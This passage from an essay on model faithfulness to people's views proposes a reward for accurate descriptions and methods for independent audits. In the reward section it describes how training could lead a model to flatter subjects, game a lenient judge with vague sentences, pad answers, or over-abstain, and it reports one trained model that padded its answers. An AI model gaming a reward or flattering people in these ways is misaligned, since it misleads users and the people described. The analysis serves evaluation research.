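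*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines language models with voting theory. It aims to produce a short list of statements, rather than a single one, so that every sizeable group has a statement it supports. A model predicts how far people would agree with statements they haven't seen, and writes new statements for groups that the existing ones leave out. In a study of what Americans thought about chatbot personalisation, 93 of 100 participants felt that a list of five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

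Both projects show that a model can learn enough about what people endorse to write text they accept, but they provide evidence about describing Brandt only by analogy.

A person can agree with a statement without recognising it as their own view. Brandt might endorse "AI consciousness deserves careful study", but so might Okoro and Ingrid Falk, so the statement could represent them as a group but would be useless as a description of any one of them. A reward for agreement favours sentences that many people can accept, whereas a description of Brandt should include what sets her apart.

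The participants had also just written down their views on the exact question, whereas a model describing a scholar may have to work from an eight-year-old article on a slightly different topic. A politician grading a summary of an unpopular vote also has much more reason to protect a reputation than ordinary participants did. The 56% figure doesn't help much either, because it measures how often people preferred one statement to another, not how accurately the reward model predicted any individual's verdict.

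### A proposed reward

The following reward combines these ideas. It is a proposal, and its weights are guesses that a developer would have to test. Before seeing any answers, someone with the subject's record lists the key points that a fair answer to the question needs. The answer then scores:

R = ½I − 3U − O − D

- **U** is the number of unsupported claims. It includes altered quotes, and inferences that the answer presents as the subject's own view.
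- **O** is the number of key points that the answer omits or gets wrong.
- **D** is the number of views more than two years old that the answer reports without a date, unless the question already fixes the date.
- **I** is 1 if the record doesn't answer some part of the question and the answer offers a relevant inference, labelled as one, with any premise that isn't the subject's own made clear. Otherwise it is 0.

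The penalty of 3 produces the same threshold as before, a 0.75 probability of being right. Suppose a model is unsure about a key point. It loses nothing if it states the point correctly, 1 if it leaves the point out, and 4 if it states something false instead (3 for the unsupported claim and 1 for the omission). If its probability of being right is p, its expected loss from answering is 4(1 − p), which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.75. A developer can raise this threshold for damaging claims.

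A claim that isn't a key point scores 0 if it is true and −3 if it is false, so padding an answer about Brandt with guesses about her career can lower the model's score but never raise it.

Suppose a user asks, "What does Ada Brandt think about AI consciousness, and does she support legal rights for AI?" The list has three key points. In 2018 she argued that no AI system of the time was conscious. In 2025 she said she was less sure about future systems. A search found nothing from her on legal rights.

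Answer A is short and confident: "Brandt argues that no existing AI system is conscious, though she is less sure about future ones. She would therefore oppose legal rights for AI."

Answer B is longer. It reads, "In 2018 Brandt argued that no existing AI system was conscious. In 2025 she said she was less sure about future systems. I found nothing from her on legal rights for AI. If she thinks rights require consciousness, which she hasn't said, her article would count against rights for the systems of 2018."

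| Term | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims (U) | 1: that she would oppose legal rights | 0 |
| Omitted key points (O) | 1: that a search found nothing on rights | 0 |
| Undated old views (D) | 1: the 2018 argument | 0 |
| Labelled inference (I) | 0 | 1 |
| Score | −3 − 1 − 1 = −5 | +0.5 |

"I don't know" would score −3, because it omits all three points. Answer A therefore scores lower, even though it gets two of the three points roughly right. Some users would disagree with that ranking, which depends heavily on the penalty for unsupported claims. If the penalty were 1 point instead of 3, Answer A would also score −3 and tie with "I don't know".

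Graders could also disagree about Answer A's first sentence, which is scored in the table as a true claim with a missing date. A stricter grader might read "no existing AI system" as a claim about the systems of 2026, which Brandt hasn't discussed. In that case U and O both rise to 2, D falls to 0, and the score drops to −8. The ranking doesn't change here, but it could if the scores were closer.

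### How the reward could go wrong

The omission term penalizes the crudest kind of vagueness. "Brandt has written about AI consciousness" contains no false claim, but it omits all three key points and scores −3. A model could still be vague about each point. "Brandt has expressed doubts about whether AI systems are conscious" is true and sounds like the first key point. A lenient judge model might count it as covering that point, and training would then push the model towards similar sentences.

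One remedy is to ask whether the sentence would also be true of people with different views. Okoro and Marta Ibarra have also expressed doubts about the AI systems of their time, so the sentence doesn't distinguish Brandt from either of them. A key point should state how specific the answer has to be, in this case by mentioning that Brandt's claim was about the systems of 2018. If the list has too much detail, though, the model will learn to recite it to users who wanted one sentence, so the list has to fit the question as well as the record.

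Flattery becomes a problem if the developer adds subjects' verdicts on their descriptions to the reward. Brandt may well prefer "In her landmark 2018 article" to "In her 2018 article". Suppose the developer adds 20 times her predicted approval, measured from 0 to 1, and the word "landmark" raises that approval from 0.7 to 0.9. The word gains 4 points for approval and loses 3 as an unsupported claim, so the model learns to flatter her. It could also learn to fix the weak steps in her argument, or to leave out the objection she finds most annoying.

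Subjects' verdicts are safer as a check on the other terms. The developer could ask Brandt to mark errors and missing points and to cite the evidence in her work, without asking how much she likes the description. The developer would correct the score if she identified a passage that the checker had misread, but not if she only disliked the tone. This loses some information, because people sometimes sense that a summary is unfair before they can say why, but the model would gain much less by pleasing the people it describes.

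Some people will deny what they said or wrote. Suppose a senator rejects an accurate summary of a speech that opposed a popular law. If training directly rewarded the senator's approval, the model would learn to leave out whatever politicians find embarrassing. The summary should instead be judged against the record of the speech, as any paraphrase would be.

A denial can still be useful. It may show that someone else with the same name gave the speech, or that the sentence came from a passage describing an opponent's argument. It may also reflect a change of mind. "I no longer think that" is new evidence about the senator's current view. If the senator says it publicly, it belongs in the record with its own date, and the model should report both the speech and the later statement.

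The last failure could do the most damage to people like Brandt. A model that answers from memory will often be less than 75% sure of her views, so under this reward it should leave them out. If most of its training questions are like that, it may learn to answer "I don't know" whenever a name is unfamiliar, even when it has a search tool. The omission term discourages this only if the model sometimes tries something better. In training like *TruthRL*'s, the model learns from differences in score between answers to the same question. If all eight answers about Brandt are "I don't know", they all score −3, so training doesn't push the model to search.

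A developer can deal with this before reinforcement learning starts by showing the model examples in which it searches for an unfamiliar scholar and reports what it finds. The developer should also include little-known people often enough during training, and compare answers only with other answers to the same question. If answers to different questions were compared, a long list of key points about Okoro's three books could count for far more than Brandt's short list.

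Even with better search, errors about Okoro will still be easier to catch than errors about Brandt, because a checker can compare an answer about Okoro with three books and many interviews. A checker that missed Brandt's 2025 interview would count an accurate sentence about it as unsupported and deduct 3 points. The model would then learn to leave out her most recent statement on the subject.

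## How could an outsider audit a model's faithfulness?

An outsider doesn't need access to a model's weights to check how faithfully it describes people. The audit needs the subjects' records, a fixed set of questions and careful graders. Nobody seems to have run one on people's views, but a researcher has done something similar for the facts of his own life.

### One man's biography

Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the incorrect facts himself. He is a software researcher in Sweden, known in his field but not to the general public. The abstract mentions 29 models, but the full results list 33. Thirteen made no error that he detected, 13 made between one and five, and seven made at least seven. Grok 4 made nine, including false awards and an invented interest in photography. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made the most errors,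 with ten or more.

A model could avoid errors by saying little. The longest answer, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which made no errors. Monperrus ranked models by errors per answer and didn't count omissions. When one model replied that there was no widely recognised figure with his name, he treated the reply as true but a different kind of failure.

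He also tested whether judge models could do the marking. Each judge received a biography and a list of the false statements he had found across all the models, and had to say which ones the biography contained. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that were right, and recall is the share of the errors that it found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
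|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best F1, but Claude Opus 4.5 found more of the errors. An auditor who planned to check every flag by hand might prefer Opus despite the false alarms. Writing accurately and checking accurately also seem to be separate skills, since GPT-4o mini made no errors in the biography it wrote of Monperrus, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four in its version.

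The study has several gaps as a template for auditing views. It covers one person, with one run per model. It can't catch models that merge two people with the same name, because Monperrus has no known namesakes, which he considers an advantage. He queried the models between April 2025 and February 2026, so the ranking compares answers from up to ten months apart. The questions were also about facts he can be certain of, such as finishing his PhD in 2008. People are less reliable about their own opinions, as the experiment with secretly reversed survey answers showed.

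### From a biography to views

An auditor should sample people by fame, field and language from lists that include obscure people, such as university staff pages, members of parliament and newspaper columnists. An audit of famous people alone would reveal little about how a model characterizes someone as obscure as Ada Brandt. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes a check of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that a model had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the checkers could confirm fell from 94% to 56%, while the share they could show to be false stayed under 2%. The rest were unverifiable. Some of those may also be false, so the figures don't establish *LLMPEDIA*'s conclusion that the model wasn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects.

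Next, the auditor builds a fixed record by collecting everything public up to a set date, saving copies, and asking each subject whether anything is missing. The choice of record can change scores a lot, and even change which model ranks higher. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked the same biographies against the web and then against Wikipedia alone. For methods that produced long answers, the share of supported claims was about 20 points lower with Wikipedia. One training method scored below the original model with the web but significantly above it with Wikipedia.

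The auditor then asks for one statement of each kind. For Brandt, the questions could be:

1. What has Ada Brandt said, in her own words, about whether AI systems are conscious?
2. What is her view on AI consciousness?
3. Would she support legal rights for AI?
4. Is she closer to Peter Okoro or Marta Ibarra on AI consciousness?

Brandt's own answer is the best evidence for the third question, so the auditor should get it before she reads any model's guess, which might sway her. She should test all the models in the same week, asking each question several times in fresh conversations, both with and without web search.

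Someone then splits the answers into claims, keeping dates and conditions attached. Each claim should count once, and irrelevant ones shouldn't count at all. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that an automatic checker had counted as supported repeated claims, irrelevant claims and sentences that made no claim. A model could raise its score by padding its answers with such material, and one of the trained models did.

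Two experts grade every claim without knowing which model made it, and the subject grades as many as they are willing to. The main question should be simple, such as "Does the record support this?" *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) shows why. The author Heather Renze had used ChatGPT to draft a book of 366 first-person anecdotes about her own life. Claude-based agents then checked the main scene of each anecdote against her memoirs, talks and other records. They confirmed 12 scenes and found 19 that the record contradicted. The other 335 were unproven, so the error rate was 5% or 97%, depending on whether unproven scenes count as errors.

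Two more AI graders each rechecked a sample of 60 anecdotes. They agreed with the original grader 95% and 98% of the time on whether the record confirmed the scene, which was fairly easy because it confirmed hardly any. Agreement fell to 63% and 82% when they had to choose among four labels. For example, one anecdote mentioned 80-hour weeks at Evernote, where Renze had worked. The original grader labeled the claim as having no anchor in the record, while the others labeled it an invented scene in a real setting, though the rules didn't define "setting".

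An unrecorded 80-hour week may well have happened, so it is reasonable to separate such claims from proven falsehoods. But a model shouldn't attribute an opinion to someone without evidence that they hold it, so an audit of how it describes people's views should count unsupported claims as errors. The auditor should still publish the share that the record contradicts.

The results should include three separate rates:

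- **Errors:** the share of claims that the record doesn't support.
- **Omissions:** the share of the key points in the record that the answers leave out.
- **Abstentions:** the share of answerable questions that the model declines to answer. If Brandt has never discussed a subject, "I found nothing" is a correct answer and doesn't belong here.

A single score would hide the trade-off between them, because a model can lower its error rate simply by saying less.

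### How many people and claims?

If each claim were independent, the number needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, would be:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an error rate of about 20% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 claims.

But claims about the same person aren't independent. If a model has confused Brandt with a namesake, most of what it says about her will be wrong. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures this bunching. It is 0 if one error about Brandt tells us nothing about the next claim, and 1 if a model gets each person either entirely right or entirely wrong. With m claims per person, the auditor has to multiply n by:

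1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five claims per person and a ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the audit needs about 541 claims. The table shows how the numbers change with m.

| Claims per person | Claims needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 541 | 109 |
| 10 | 910 | 91 |
| 20 | 1,647 | 83 |

If the auditor collects 20 claims per person instead of five, the grading triples but the audit needs only 26 fewer people. It needs at least 74 people no matter how many claims the auditor collects about each. ρ = 0.3 is an assumption, so a pilot should estimate ρ first.

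These numbers are for one overall rate. An auditor who wants the same precision separately for famous and obscure people, or for quotes and placements, needs that many claims in each group. Small audits can still find serious errors, but they can't rank models. With ten volunteers and five claims each, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

### When the subject and the experts disagree

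Suppose a model writes that Brandt "became more open to conscious machines in 2025". Both experts accept this as a paraphrase of her interview remark, "I am less sure about the systems still to come." Brandt rejects it because she meant that she now doubts anyone could tell whether a machine was conscious, though the interview fits either reading.

The auditor should first ask her for evidence, and the experts should grade the claim again if she points to a passage they missed. If the record is ambiguous, as it is here, the auditor should mark the claim as disputed and calculate the error rate twice, counting disputed claims first as errors and then as correct. If 90 of 500 claims are clear errors and 20 are disputed, the error rate is between 18% and 22%.

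Whether the record or the subject has more authority depends on the kind of statement. The record still settles what someone said, but the subject's own answer should normally decide whether an inferred view is right. When a statement places Brandt's position relative to Okoro's and Ibarra's, she can correct the description of her own position but has no special authority over the descriptions of theirs.

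Subjects can also correct an audit's grades. In Renze's audit, the AI grader flagged some statements about her education as false, and she confirmed that they were true. Her rulings took precedence over the grader's, which makes sense for facts about her schooling, but this also let the person with the most at stake overrule the grader, a risk Renze acknowledges. Auditors should therefore publish how often subjects overturned a grade, and in which direction.

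### Checking a judge model on new errors

Hand-grading thousands of claims is expensive, so an auditor may want a judge model to do most of it. Monperrus's results don't show that this would work, because his judges had a list of known errors and, as he points out, couldn't detect an error that wasn't on it. A judge in an audit of views would have to compare each claim with the person's record and find errors that nobody had listed.

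The way to test this is to have people grade a random sample of claims about subjects who played no part in developing the judge, and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. Two numbers matter: q₁, the share of correct claims that the judge passes, and q₀, the share of wrong claims that it flags. If the judge passes a share P of all the claims in the audit, the model's true accuracy A is approximately:

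A = (P + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. Its example is a judge that passes 90% of correct claims and flags 70% of wrong ones. If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, that judge passes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87% of them, so the error rate looks like 13%, which is too high. If a model gets 40% wrong, the judge passes 66%, so the error rate looks like 34%, which is too low. Putting 87% into the formula gives the first model's true accuracy, (0.87 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 95%.

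The correction adds uncertainty, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates too. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − A)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + A²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here n is the number of claims the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct claims in the hand-graded sample. Suppose the true error rate is 20% and the judge can grade an unlimited number of claims. With the judge in the example, the auditor would still need to hand-grade about 490 random claims to estimate the error rate to within 5 points. That is twice the 246 needed without a judge, so using this one would waste effort. With a judge that was right 95% of the time on both wrong and correct claims, the auditor would need to hand-grade only about 90.

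A judge can also be good at some tasks and bad at others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can become biased when a judge's performance is uneven across a test. Checking a quote mostly means matching words, whereas checking a placement means reading several people's work. The auditor should therefore estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for each kind of statement, and ideally for each model under test, in case the judge is more lenient towards some models' style.

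The auditor can also test the judge with planted errors. They can take accurate sentences about Brandt and drop a date, change "is not" to "cannot be", or credit her words to Okoro, then see which changes the judge misses. The detection rate shouldn't go into the formula, though, because real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

All this assumes that the human grades are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if they aren't, q₀ and q₁ measure only how well the judge agrees with the graders. If the experts and the judge both overlook missing dates, the judge will look accurate. This is another reason to have subjects grade some of the claims.

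### Repeating the audit

An audit goes out of date when a company changes its model or its search system, and newer models aren't always more faithful. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard that measures how often models hallucinate when summarising a document they have been given. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses when it answers from memory, but its rate when summarising was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that says "I don't know" when it lacks an answer may still summarise Brandt's article with claims that aren't in it.

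To find out what changed, the auditor should run the old and new models on the same day if both are still available. If only the answers with search got worse, the cause is probably the search system or the web pages it found. The auditor should also update the record each time, or a model that correctly reports a new interview will seem to have made it up.

The same people should take part in each round, because some are harder to describe than others and a new sample would add noise. Two independent audits with margins of error of 5 points each can only measure a change to within about 7 points. But if the names are public, a company could improve its model's answers about only those people. A good compromise is to replace a minority of the panel each round and keep the current names confidential.

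Some organisations already monitor chatbots continuously, though they test news, public facts and political questions rather than individuals' views. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a series of reports with a ten-week test and plans more over the coming year. It checks, among other things, whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) called independent monitoring essential and said it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis.

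Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* asks models the same questions in several languages, in some cases with search both on and off. In September 2026 it found that Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian when answering in Ukrainian but rejected the label when answering in French. The answers in both languages acknowledged the party's ties to Russia, but the French ones used a narrower meaning of "pro-Russian". An audit in one language would have missed this difference. But *Narrative Monitor* found no meaningful difference between languages on two questions about US elections.

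Even frequent outside tests measure only the answers to an auditor's own questions. To find out how many users saw a false claim about Brandt, an auditor would need access to company logs, with users' privacy protected. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI has said there is now broad agreement that companies should submit to independent auditors with access to their systems.

### Do corrections last?

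An audit will find errors that subjects want fixed. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) had 303 EU residents check GPT-4o's guesses about them, and 72% said they would want models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. People in the EU can already demand corrections under data protection law, but there is little systematic evidence on whether the corrections last.

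Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that assistants will find or use it. In August 2026, Full Fact listed false claims that chatbots had repeated both before and after it published articles about those claims. James Keene alleges that a false claim about a life sentence reappeared in Google's AI Overviews a year after Google apologised for it. Changing a model's weights isn't a dependable remedy yet either. Staufer and Morehouse note that it is still hard to guarantee that editing a model or making it forget information will work, and that models can relearn what developers removed.

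An auditor can test whether a correction worked by asking the question many times. If none of n answers contains the false claim, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears in less than about 3/n of answers. Thirty answers without the claim rule out a rate above 10% at that confidence, and 300 rule out a rate above 1%. The auditor should vary the wording and the search setting, and repeat the test after the next model release. They should also check that the model still answers accurately about the person, since a company could remove the false claim by blocking the person's name.

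Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, propose a classification of such failures and link them to legal principles. An auditor could use the classification to help explain to a regulator why a particular error matters.

### What the audit asks of its subjects

Participants in Staufer and Morehouse's study took about 12 minutes on average to check only three short facts each, such as their eye color or native language. Reading several accounts of one's own work and citing the passages those accounts get wrong would take much longer. If five models each answered four questions three times, Brandt would have 60 answers to read. The auditor should give her a small random selection, leave the rest to the experts, and pay her.

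Busy people will refuse to take part, and those who agree may be unusual, perhaps because they are better known or have already noticed an error about themselves. The experts should therefore grade answers about everyone in the sample, including people who declined. If they find similar error rates in the two groups, the volunteers are probably a reasonable guide to the rest. Auditing answers about a person's published work without their help is no more intrusive than reviewing a book. Questions about opinions a person hasn't stated are more intrusive, especially on religion or politics, and the auditor should ask the model such questions about private people only with their consent.

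The audit can also harm its subjects. To test a model, the auditor has to get it to make statements about real people, some of them false and damaging. Publishing the full answers would put those statements online, where other models could draw on them. Renze withheld the anecdotes and released only dates and verdicts, which protects her but stops readers from checking the grades. An auditor could publish the rates and the grading rules, share the answers with researchers who agree to keep them confidential, and quote an example only if the subject approves.

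Brandt's private answer on AI rights also needs protection. If the auditor pasted it into a chatbot to grade the models' guesses, the chatbot's company might store the answer or train on it. In Staufer and Morehouse's tool, the correct values participants entered stayed in their own browsers. An auditor could similarly have a person compare Brandt's answer with the models' guesses and record only whether they matched.
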